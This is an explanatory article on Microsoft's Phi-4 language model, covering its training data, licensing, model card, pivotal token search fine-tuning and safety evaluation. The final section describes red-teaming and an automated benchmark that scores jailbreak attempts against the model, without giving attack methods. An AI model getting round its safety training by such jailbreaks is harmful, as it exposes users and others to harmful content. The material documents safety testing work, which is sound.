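# Microsoft's Phi-4: The Technical Report and Model Card

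## What Microsoft released: the model, the report and the model card

Phi-4 is a language model that Microsoft Research introduced in December 2024. It has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns input into output. That was small for its time, and two of the models Microsoft compared it with had 70 billion or more. Like other language models, Phi-4 reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers by predicting one token after another. Since January 2025 Microsoft has offered it with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run or alter the model on their own machine.

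Microsoft published two main documents about Phi-4, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) and the *Phi-4 Model Card* (Microsoft Research, 2024). A model card is a short reference page that accompanies a model's files, and this one is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The two documents overlap but differ somewhat, and in a few places the card alone gives a more favorable picture of the model.

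Readers of both documents need to know some terms. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. For Phi-4, Microsoft did this with example answers, followed by two rounds of training on pairs of better and worse replies. Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmark scores lose their meaning if there is contamination, which is when the questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. In red teaming, testers check a model's safety by trying to make it misbehave.

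### Better data in place of size

Microsoft began the Phi series in 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources its Phi-4 small language model* (2025) describes Phi-4 as the fourth iteration. The title of the first paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, roughly expresses the idea that a small model trained on clear, instructive text might keep up with a much larger one trained on whatever the web contains. Phi-1.5 followed later that year, and then Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Phi-2* page, its training data added synthetic texts and filtered websites to the sources used for Phi-1.5. Phi-3, released in 2024, included a 14-billion-parameter version, so Phi-4 is no bigger than its predecessor.

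Synthetic data is text that a language model has written or rewritten. Abdin and colleagues call human-made text "organic", and they argue that synthetic text has advantages over it. A person writing up a math problem may put the answer first, after working it out on scrap paper. A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so it can learn little from such a page. Model-written text is easier to learn from because every token follows from the earlier ones. A model may also treat a fact that appears only in forum posts as unlikely to come up in a chat, and rewriting the fact in an assistant's voice makes it easier to retrieve.

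The team built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset. Each began with "seeds", such as excerpts from web pages, books and code that the team chose for their difficulty and educational value. A chain of prompts turned the seeds into exercises, discussions or worked reasoning, and in some cases a model criticized and revised its own drafts. To select questions, the researchers had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were completely inconsistent. The process still depended on human writing, because small errors in a seed badly damaged the synthetic documents derived from it.

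Abdin and colleagues also tested how far the idea could go. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Against the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 it gained 12.1 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but lost 14.8 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Textbook-style data seems to teach reasoning well and facts badly. When the team later compared mixtures on smaller runs, one weighted heavily toward synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average than the mixture they eventually chose. They kept more web text anyway, to protect the model's factual knowledge. The final pretraining mixture was:

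| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code (raw and synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Acquired sources, such as academic texts and books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Abdin and colleagues write that synthetic data makes up the bulk of the training data. That is true if one adds web rewrites, which are web pages reworded by a model, to the 40% labeled synthetic. But it is true only when repeats are counted, because the model saw the synthetic text many times during training. If each distinct token is counted once, synthetic text and rewrites together make up less than a fifth of the total, not including synthetic code.

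Microsoft Research gives the scale of training in the card: 9.8 trillion tokens and 21 days on 1,920 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which works out at just under a million chip-hours. (Abdin and colleagues round the token count to about 10 trillion.)

Phi-4 has the same number of parameters as the largest Phi-3 model compared with it, and nearly the same architecture. After pretraining alone, Phi-4 was 8.9 points ahead on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.7 behind on TriviaQA, so the training recipe clearly mattered. The comparison is weaker evidence for synthetic data in particular, because Microsoft also changed the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the way the model attends to earlier text and the selection of organic sources.

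### From a research license to the MIT license

Microsoft released Phi-4 in stages and missed its own target date. Microsoft's *Commit History* (2024) for the Hugging Face repository records a first upload of files on 11 December 2024. ecekamar (2024) announced the model publicly on 13 December in *Introducing Phi-4*. At first, users could get it only through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI developers, and only under a research license. Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Phi-4, a 14B parameter state-of-the-art small language model* reported that Microsoft had promised a Hugging Face release the following week.

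Developers were soon running unofficial copies of Phi-4. Simon Willison (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a blog post with the same title as Microsoft's report, could not figure out how to access the model on Azure but had an unofficial copy running by 15 December. The copies varied in quality. One uploader, smcleod, in *phi-4 / README.md*, posted a mirror of the Azure files with a converted tokenizer that seemed "a bit off". When asked for a joke, that version produced a long string of fragments that kept repeating the word "teaspoon".

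In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint attached to one of the unofficial copies, nightflightdk argued that the authors had the right to finish validating the model before its weights went public. Others replied that Microsoft had broken its promise to upload the model that week. The Stack's *Microsoft open sources Phi-4 model trained mostly on synthetic data* quotes a good-humored post by Microsoft's Shital Shah about the many requests for the weights and the "bootlegged" copies.

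On 8 January 2025 Microsoft published the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT license, a permissive license common in open-source software. In December, The Decoder had thought a more restrictive research license likely (*Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license*, 2024). Microsoft had moved Phi-2 from a non-commercial license to MIT a year before the Phi-4 release (Willison, *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*, 2024).

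The MIT license is much more permissive than the research license it replaced. The research license, preserved in full in an early upload by piero2c, *Change tags*, allowed use "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". Users could run the model but could not distribute it or offer it to others as a stand-alone hosted service. The MIT license, preserved in a user's copy of Microsoft's *phi-4 / LICENSE*, lets people use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, provided that the copyright and permission notices stay with all copies or substantial portions.

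The research license also prohibited unlawful use and the creation of malware, and the absence of such a term from the MIT license drew less attention. The law still applies to anyone who commits fraud with Phi-4, but Microsoft can no longer treat misuse as a breach of its license.

Developers mostly welcomed the new terms. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/phi-4*, had hoped for the MIT license and described Phi-4 as another model of roughly GPT-4's class that could run on a good laptop. Compressed versions from the community were available the same day. Anastassia Kornilova's *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?* explains what the license allows. Companies may use Phi-4 in commercial products. They may also train other models on its output, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict for their own models, and fine-tune it without having to name the result after the original, a requirement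 Meta imposes for Llama 3.

Kornilova was less enthusiastic about what Microsoft disclosed about the data. Kornilova argued that the license makes Phi-4 open-source software in the usual sense, but that "open source AI" requires more, and that Microsoft had neither clearly defined its "high-quality" educational content nor given much detail about the post-training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* (2026) entry supports this. It lists the weights and an approved license, but no datasets and no source code for training or evaluation. Outsiders can therefore use and probe Phi-4 freely, but they cannot rebuild it or search its training data.

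### Reading the card as a prospective user

In the card, Microsoft Research describes Phi-4 as a tool for language-model research and a building block for generative AI features, primarily in English. It recommends the model when memory or computing power is scarce, when answers must come quickly, and when the task calls for reasoning and logic. The first recommendation is plausible, since the model runs on a single graphics chip, according to Microsoft Research's *Phi-4* (2025) leaflet, and Willison's laptop version was a 7.7-gigabyte download.

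Despite its heading, the "Out-of-Scope Use Cases" entry does not rule out any use, so a company could not learn from it whether Phi-4 is fit to screen job applicants. Microsoft Research writes that it has not designed or evaluated the model for every purpose, so developers should test it for accuracy, safety and fairness before using it, especially in high-risk settings, and should obey the laws that apply to them.

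Further down the page the guidance becomes more concrete. Microsoft Research lists several known limitations:

- The model performs worse in languages other than English, and may do worse in varieties of English that are rare in its training data.
- It can reproduce stereotypes, under-represent groups of people and generate offensive content, even after safety training.
- It can make up plausible but false or outdated information.
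- Its experience of code is mostly Python with a handful of common packages, so users should manually verify all API uses (calls to outside software components) in scripts that involve other packages or languages.

The last item contains a mistake. According to the model card, most of Phi-4's training data is based on Python, but all code together made up only a fifth of the pretraining mixture. Microsoft presumably means most of the code, and the practical advice holds either way.

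Developers are responsible for most of the remaining work. Microsoft Research wants them to assess Phi-4 further and take additional steps to reduce bias before using it in decisions about housing, employment or credit. It also asks them to build extra safeguards into applications that give legal or health advice. Developers should tell people that they are using an AI system, and can give the model trusted documents to base its answers on. They should also screen its output with safety classifiers or their own solution, and take care that their applications do not break the law through fraud, spam or malware.

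Microsoft Research also highly recommends using a service such as Azure AI Content Safety, the company's own content filter. In the December announcement, ecekamar writes that Azure can detect, among other things, attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt, protected material, and answers with no basis in the source text. These filters are separate from the model, so a developer who downloads the weights and runs them locally gets only the model's own safety training unless they add filters themselves.

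The model card's cautions are advice, because the MIT license sets no conditions on the purpose of use and Microsoft Research states at the end of the out-of-scope entry that nothing in the card is "a restriction or modification to the license". A developer who skips the recommended bias assessment or turns off every filter still has the right to use Phi-4. The early card that piero2c uploaded contained the same sentence, but it had much less effect there because the research license, which Microsoft later replaced with the MIT license, had its own restrictions.

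### Where the card and the report differ

The model card includes a table of seven capability benchmarks but no safety scores. It outlines Microsoft's approach to safety testing, which combined automated tests with attacks by the company's AI Red Team, and then refers readers to the report. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" includes safety scores and a short account of the red-team exercise, so anyone assessing Phi-4 for a public-facing product needs to read it as well.

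Microsoft trained Phi-4 on many languages, but Microsoft Research writes in the model card that the model "is not intended to support multilingual use". Abdin and colleagues describe collecting text in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Japanese, among other languages, so that the model could handle a wide range of them. They also chose a tokenizer partly for its multilingual support and added post-training data for 40 languages. About 8% of the overall data was multilingual, according to the card. A team building a Spanish service can expect Phi-4 to answer in Spanish, but would need to check the quality and safety of those answers itself because Microsoft does not vouch for them.

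The model card and the technical report differ most on instruction following. According to the card, post-training served "to ensure precise instruction adherence". Yet Abdin and colleagues concede that Phi-4 has trouble following instructions strictly, particularly when a user asks for a set table layout or bullet structure, and they call this a real weakness. The card's table omits IFEval, the benchmark that exposed it. The card also doesn't mention that Microsoft tuned the model mainly for single questions rather than long conversations, or that it may give long, elaborate answers to simple ones. These facts are more useful than the general warning about offensive content to someone who wants a component that reliably returns text in a fixed format.

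An earlier draft of the card, included in piero2c's upload, had a paragraph explaining that a model of this size cannot store much world knowledge and suggesting a search engine as a remedy. Microsoft dropped that paragraph from the published card. The report still includes the warning, and Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that invents a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name.

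### The data summary of November 2025

Almost a year after the release, Microsoft added a third document to the repository, a data summary dated 24 November 2025. The summary is a questionnaire about the training data, and Microsoft (2025) answers some of the questions plainly. The company used public datasets, commercially licensed data and synthetic data. It stopped collecting data at the end of June 2024 and began training on the data on 1 October.

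Other answers give almost nothing away:

- For the amount of training text, Microsoft enters "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", a range whose top is ten thousand times its bottom. It looks like a box on a form, and the card in the same repository has the actual figure of 9.8 trillion.
- On whether it used personal data, Microsoft replies that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".
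- It answers the question about copyrighted, trademarked or patented material in much the same way.
- Asked whether it obtained other private datasets from third parties, Microsoft says it cannot provide the information because the underlying data is unavailable, and offers loss, corruption or "other access limitations" as examples.

The last of these is the strangest, because Abdin and colleagues had written a year earlier that the team acquired external datasets of questions and answers. Perhaps they were all commercially licensed, a category the form covers separately, but readers can't tell from the summary.

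The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades such summaries, assessed this one on 31 March 2026. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026) evaluation gave it 33.3% for transparency, a D, and 24.54% for usefulness, an F, the lowest result among the summaries AIAL had assessed by then. In the section on the document as a whole, the summary did well on accessibility and consistency, although AIAL faulted its date format. It did very badly on content, scoring zero for the sections on scraped data and user data, which were missing or held only a generic statement. AIAL mistakenly described the personal-data question as one about "public data", but this hardly affects the result, since Microsoft's reply answers neither question.

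AIAL marked the document against a template from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), released in July 2025, describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Microsoft does not present the document as that summary, but AIAL assumed that readers would take it for one because its structure closely follows the template.

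The duty did not yet apply to Phi-4, because *Article 111* of the Act gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The model does appear to be large enough to be covered. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission's guidelines cover language-generating models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, and the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts Phi-4 at about 8 × 10²³. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing early, and AIAL's grades are not a finding that it broke the law. They do suggest that the file would need a good deal of work before the deadline.

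In spring 2026, the European Open Source AI Index still listed Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, an April 2025 model built on Phi-4, as the latest text models in the Phi line. Microsoft still offers the original Phi-4 on Hugging Face and in its own catalog, where the entry has reached version 8 and is labeled "Preview".

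## How Phi-4 was trained to answer: fine-tuning and pivotal token search

Abdin and colleagues post-trained Phi-4 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. The first DPO round was unusual because in most pairs each answer was a single token, which the team found with a new method called pivotal token search (PTS). The second round was fairly standard.

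### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT used about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many as pretraining. The data covered math, coding, reasoning, conversation, safety and "model identity", presumably how Phi-4 replies when a user asks what it is. Some prompts came from public datasets and others from language models. For each prompt, the team generated several answers and had a language model pick the best one, so Phi-4 learned to chat largely from machine-written examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was 1/300 of the peak rate in pretraining.

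An example answer teaches a model what to write, but not what makes another answer worse. Pairs of answers add that information.

### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

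Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability in a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before the round. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. (*MuSC* (2025), a paper on instruction following, prints the same formula with one bracket out of place.)

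The first fraction is the factor by which the preferred answer has become more likely since the round began, and the second is the same factor for the rejected answer. Both start at 1, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the ratio of the first fraction to the second and falls as that ratio grows. It can therefore fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

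The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Every token in an answer of several hundred therefore affects the loss, including those that had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Abdin and colleagues designed pivotal token search (PTS) to address this problem.

### Tokens that decide an answer

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the idea with GPT-4o's solution to an algebra problem from the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o is the OpenAI model that also generated some of Phi-4's training data. In the problem, x³ + 3x² + 4x − 11 = 0 has roots a, b and c, and x³ + rx² + sx + t = 0 has roots a+b, b+c and c+a. The task is to find t, which is 23. The constant term in a cubic of this form is minus the product of the roots, so it is easy to drop the minus sign.

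The team took one of GPT-4o's answers, cut it off after each token in turn, and sampled 529 new completions from each point. The share of completions that reached the correct answer, 23, is an estimate of the chance of success at that point. The chance began at 0.31, and only two tokens changed it by 0.2 or more. The token "negative", in GPT-4o's explanation of what t corresponds to, raised it from 0.42 to 0.93. Shortly afterwards, the token "(a", which opens the expression (a+b)(b+c)(c+a), lowered it from 0.95 to 0.71.

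These numbers also imply that GPT-4o's most likely next token, "product", usually led to a wrong answer. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. GPT-4o gave "negative" a probability of 0.31, so for the average to be 0.42, the other tokens together must have had a success rate of only about 0.19. "Product", at 0.66, made up nearly all of the remaining 0.69 probability.

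A pivotal token need not be an error, though. The expression that "(a" begins is correct, but GPT-4o did worse after starting to write it at that point. One of Phi-4's training pairs shows the same thing. The problem contains the equation 1/(2x) = (r−x)/7, and the answer so far ends with "clear the fractions by". The preferred continuation is "cross-multiplying" rather than "multiplying both sides by". Both are valid algebra, but the model was more reliable after the first. Abdin and colleagues hope that such pairs steer Phi-4 toward the approaches it handles best.

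Pivotal tokens often look trivial to a human reader. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches a model's reasoning at selected tokens. On problems from AIME, an American math competition, the most common branching tokens were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "−". On the 2024 problems, 83% of branching points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

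The algebra answer also shows why full-length pairs make training less precise. Many of its tokens were less likely than "negative" but made little difference to the result, and in ordinary DPO they would add noise. The token "(a" is a worse problem. It had a probability of only 0.12 and appears in an answer that turned out to be correct, so training on the whole answer would strongly raise its probability, even though it made a correct answer less likely. Abdin and colleagues add that once two answers have diverged, comparing their later tokens means little.

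### The search, step by step

Testing every token of every answer would take an enormous amount of computing, so PTS uses a form of binary search:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer and one full response to it. Estimate the chance of success before the response begins by sampling completions and checking them, against the known answer for math or with a suite of tests for code. At the end of the response the chance is simply 1 or 0.
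2. If the chance changes by less than a set threshold between the start and end of a segment, drop the segment. Otherwise split it in two, estimate the chance at the split, and treat each half the same way.
3. When a segment is down to one token and its effect still reaches the threshold, keep that token as pivotal.
4. Build a DPO pair. The question and the response up to the pivotal token become the prompt. A token that raises the chance of success becomes the preferred answer, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected answer.

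The split in step 2 is at the midpoint of the accumulated log probabilities rather than of the length. Long stretches in which the model was nearly certain of every token therefore have little effect on where the split falls. In step 4, the team found it effective to draw both tokens from completions the search had already sampled.

Abdin and colleagues used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones. If a model starts with a 95% chance of solving a question, no first token can raise that chance by 0.2. By the averaging rule, first tokens that lower it by that much must be unlikely, or the average would fall below 95%.

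The search can miss pivotal tokens when effects inside a segment cancel. Suppose that in the algebra example a split falls just before "(a". The chance of success starts at 0.95 in the remaining segment and ends at 1, since the answer was correct. The net change is 0.05, so the search drops the segment and misses the fall to 0.71 inside it. A segment that runs from just before "negative" to just after "(a" goes from 0.42 to 0.71, a rise of 0.29, although "negative" alone added 0.51. With a threshold of 0.2 the search would still split this segment, but with a threshold of 0.3 it would stop there and miss "negative". Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that PTS is sure to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves more or less steadily in one direction.

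Abdin and colleagues also write that PTS finds only pivotal tokens, which is true only if the estimates are accurate. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, object that a fixed threshold of 0.2 does not account for sampling noise. The amount of noise depends on the number of completions per estimate. With 20, a token with no effect would seem to shift a 50% chance of success by 0.2 or more about a quarter of the time. With 529, this would almost never happen. Abdin and colleagues report using 529 for their illustration but do not give the number for the training data, so readers cannot tell how many of the training pairs resulted from noise.

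The first DPO round contained about 250,000 pairs:

| Data in the first DPO round | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generic multiple-choice questions | 132,859 | 53.1% |
| Math | 76,552 | 30.6% |
| C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust | 21,806 | 8.7% |
| Python | 16,080 | 6.4% |
| "Unknown" and safety | 3,000 | 1.2% |

"Unknown" refers to examples that teach the model to respond that it doesn't know an answer. Microsoft counts them together with safety data, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 3,000 pairs concerned safety.

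### GPT-4o as judge

PTS works only where a program can check the answer. For everything else, Abdin and colleagues used a second round with pairs of full-length answers. They took prompts from public instruction datasets, added some on safety, and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4t (presumably GPT-4 Turbo) and Phi-4 itself. They then had GPT-4o list the faults of each answer, discuss the differences, and score each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and detail. The preferred answer was the one with the higher accuracy score or the higher average.

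| Data in the second DPO round | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any model against any other, by accuracy | 532,000 | 63.2% |
| Any model against any other, by overall score | 266,000 | 31.6% |
| "Unknown" and safety | 43,842 | 5.2% |

GPT-4o was therefore judging some of its own answers, and Phi-4 may have learned GPT-4o's preferences as well as its standards of accuracy. GPT-4o was also instructed not to penalize an answer for being too detailed or too concise unless the question asked for a particular level of detail. Abdin and colleagues attribute Phi-4's long-windedness to the amount of step-by-step reasoning in its training data, but this instruction probably contributed too.

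### Teaching the model to admit ignorance

Without special training, Phi-4 would almost never decline to answer when it lacked the information. Asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name. The team used pretraining to give the model as many facts as possible and post-training to teach it the limits of its knowledge.

Microsoft started with trivia questions and ran Phi-4 on each one several times to measure how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o supplied a correct answer, a polite refusal, a bogus version of the question, and a refusal to answer the bogus version. For example, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic might become one about an unknown "Edgar Greenwood".

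SFT trained Phi-4 to answer questions it usually got right and to refuse those it usually got wrong, along with all bogus questions. The DPO pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal if Phi-4 sometimes got the question right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it sometimes got the question wrong. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, which are usually enough to show whether it is an answer or a refusal.

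This training can lower the score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts. The published score is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of *attempted* questions answered correctly. It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Abdin and colleagues give a hypothetical example:

- A model that always guesses gets 6% right and 94% wrong. Both shares are 6%, so its F1 score is 6%.
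- After refusal training the model gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines the other 94%. It is right on 3% of all questions and on 50% of those it attempts. The F1 score is 2 × 0.03 × 0.5 / (0.03 + 0.5), or about 5.7%. (Abdin and colleagues give it as 5.6%.)

The second model gives 3 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 94, and most users would prefer it, but it scores lower. Phi-4's own score fell from 3.7 after SFT to 3.0 in the finished model. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 declined a growing share of questions during post-training, which fits their explanation, but a low F1 score alone could reflect either caution or a lack of knowledge. After Phi-4's release, people disputed how much knowledge it has.

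### What each stage contributed

To see what the two DPO rounds added, the team scored the model after SFT alone, after SFT with either round, and after all three stages. Researchers call this kind of comparison an ablation. These are some of the results from late 2024:

| Benchmark | SFT only | With PTS round | With judged round | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
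| MATH (competition math) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLUPro (many academic subjects) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The PTS round accounts for essentially all of the gain on MATH. Each round helped on GPQA, and the two together helped more. The judged round contributed the most to the gain on ArenaHard, but a GPT-4 model also grades that benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that such models rate highly.

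The judged round lowered Phi-4's DROP score by more than 10 points, whether or not PTS came first. Abdin and colleagues believe the DROP score misrepresents the model's ability, but they do not explain the fall. On IFEval, either round alone lowered the SFT score by 3.2 points, so Phi-4's trouble with strict formatting got somewhat worse during DPO. The researchers attribute that trouble partly to the training data's focus on question answering and reasoning.

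The table is limited evidence for PTS itself. It gives single scores without margins of error, and the version of GPQA that the team used has only 198 questions, so PTS's 1.2-point lead over the judged round amounts to two or three questions. The rounds also differed in their prompts, the number of pairs, the length of the answers and how the team chose the better answer. More than half of the pairs in the PTS round came from multiple-choice questions, the format that GPQA and MMLUPro use. A fairer test would compare single-token pairs with ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers to the same questions, but Abdin and colleagues do not report one.

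The ablation also doesn't include a safety benchmark, so readers can't tell from it whether the small amount of safety data in the PTS round had any effect, or which stage made Phi-4 safer.

### Later work on pivotal tokens

A developer called codelion put an open-source version of PTS on GitHub in May 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *Pivotal Token Search*. Researchers have since found plenty of evidence that single tokens can decide an answer, but less evidence about whether training on them is worthwhile.

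*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a theory of why these sudden shifts happen. Li, Karan and Chen treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong solutions, and show that a narrow "critical window" appears when the text so far commits the model to a smaller group. They also cut answers short and had three models, none of them Phi-4, finish them again. On seven math and reasoning benchmarks, the windows often coincided with important mistakes.

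Ko and colleagues ran the closest test of PTS as a training method, using seven models and three math benchmarks. They looked only at what they call cliff tokens, which lower the chance of success by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. They then restarted failed answers just before or just after the first cliff token. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time from just before the token and 23% of the time from just after it. But of the 358 answers that contained at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended correctly, sometimes because the model noticed its mistake and went back.

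Ko and colleagues also trained models on single-token pairs at these points, and accuracy improved, which supports the basic idea behind PTS on models that Microsoft did not train. The gains were smaller when the model had been almost certain of the harmful token. In the Qwen and Llama families, such cases made up a larger share of cliff tokens in larger models, so single-token training may help larger models less.

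The other objection is that the search takes a lot of computation. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for 1,610 combinations of model and problem, or about two and a half hours each. They tested tokens one after another, so the binary search in PTS should be faster, but it still requires many completions per question. Other researchers look for important tokens without sampling. *ConfPO* (2025) uses the model's own confidence to choose them, which requires no extra computation. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) scores tokens for risk and compares its method with several that keep full-length answers but reweight or select the tokens within them.

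These shortcuts can pick the wrong tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be uncertain only because two options mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Sampling completions avoids this mistake because both options lead to the same results. *TIDE* (2026) therefore uses resampling as one of two reference standards for checking signals that take less compute.

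Microsoft did not repeat PTS for its next model in the line. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with long worked answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. For a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Microsoft added a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 math problems. Phi-4-reasoning wrote eight answers to each problem, and a set of rules scored them, mainly for correctness. Every token in an answer received the same credit, which PTS was meant to avoid. Even so, 90 training steps raised the model's AIME score by more than 10%.

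The new model started from the finished Phi-4, so it inherited whatever PTS had done for that model. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues also tried starting from a checkpoint without post-training. Both starting points led to similar results on reasoning benchmarks, and the team chose the finished Phi-4 because it did slightly better on safety. The new model could evidently learn from o3-mini's worked answers whatever PTS had added to Phi-4's reasoning.

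## How Microsoft tested Phi-4's safety and what the results show

All three stages of Phi-4's post-training included safety examples. Microsoft's evidence that they worked comes from an automated benchmark, in which GPT-4o chatted with the model and graded its replies, and from two weeks of probing by the company's AI Red Team (AIRT). Phi-4 scored well on most of the benchmark's measures and badly on one. Microsoft published only one paragraph about the red team's work, with no numbers.

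### Safety data and the break-fix cycle

Abdin and colleagues modified public preference datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness and added several in-house datasets to cover Microsoft's own harm categories. Safety data made up a small part of the DPO data, and they don't report its share of the SFT data.

Much of this method came from Phi-3. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

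1. Collect safety data, including new examples based on the red team's feedback.
2. Train the model on this data, mixed with ordinary preference data, in both SFT and DPO.
3. Run safety benchmarks and choose release candidates.
4. Give the candidates to AIRT, which tries to make them produce harmful content.
5. List the weaknesses and go back to the first stage.

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of AIRT's prompts. Some of that gain may not extend to other prompts, because the team built training data around weaknesses that AIRT reported.

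Phi-4 went through at least part of the same cycle. Abdin and colleagues write that AIRT found several risky behaviors and that "further rounds of safety post-training" addressed them. They don't give the number of rounds or a before-and-after comparison like the one for Phi-3. They describe no post-training stages other than SFT and DPO, so the further rounds may have repeated those two with more safety data.

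### How the benchmark works

Microsoft had used its Responsible AI (RAI) benchmark on earlier Phi models. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI Applications* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. One language model plays a user and talks to the model being tested. Experts write a template for the user's character and goals, with blanks for details such as the topic. Another language model grades the conversation, following guidelines that define the harm, give examples and specify what counts as a defect. The defect rate is the number of defective samples divided by the total.

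For Phi-4, GPT-4o simulated the conversations and graded the replies. In four of the five categories, it scored replies from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). A score of 1 or more counted as a defect for third-party content, such as song lyrics and book text, and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. For the two categories of harmful content, the threshold was 3. The fifth category, grounding, has no defect rate. Its score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely a reply is based on the information in the prompt, and higher is better.

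GPT-4's grades do not always match those of human annotators. Magooda and colleagues compared the two on 266 grounding examples, scored from 1 to 5, and found that they gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one point of each other in 80.5%. GPT-4 also sometimes gave the same sample different grades, so the team had it grade several times and used the most common result. They conclude that defect rates are useful for comparing systems but cannot show how often harm will occur in real use, and they advise treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound.

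### Four reasonable scores and one bad one

Abdin and colleagues compared Phi-4 with three Phi-3 models, two versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B:

| Category | Phi-4 | Phi-3 (14B) | Best of the other seven | Phi-4's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (higher is better) | 4.619 | 4.787 | 4.787 (Phi-3 14B) | 5th |
| Third-party content | 0.121 | 0.251 | 0.251 (Phi-3 14B) | 1st |
| Continuing harmful content | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.003 (Phi-3 7B) | 8th |
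| Summarizing harmful content | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.082 (Llama 3 8B) | 2nd |
| Jailbreaks | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.107 (Phi-3 7B) | 1st |

Phi-4's clearest success was on third-party content, where its defect rate was less than half that of any other model. Its grounding score was unremarkable, though only 0.08 points separated second place from fifth. It did slightly better than the 14B Phi-3 on summarizing harmful content.

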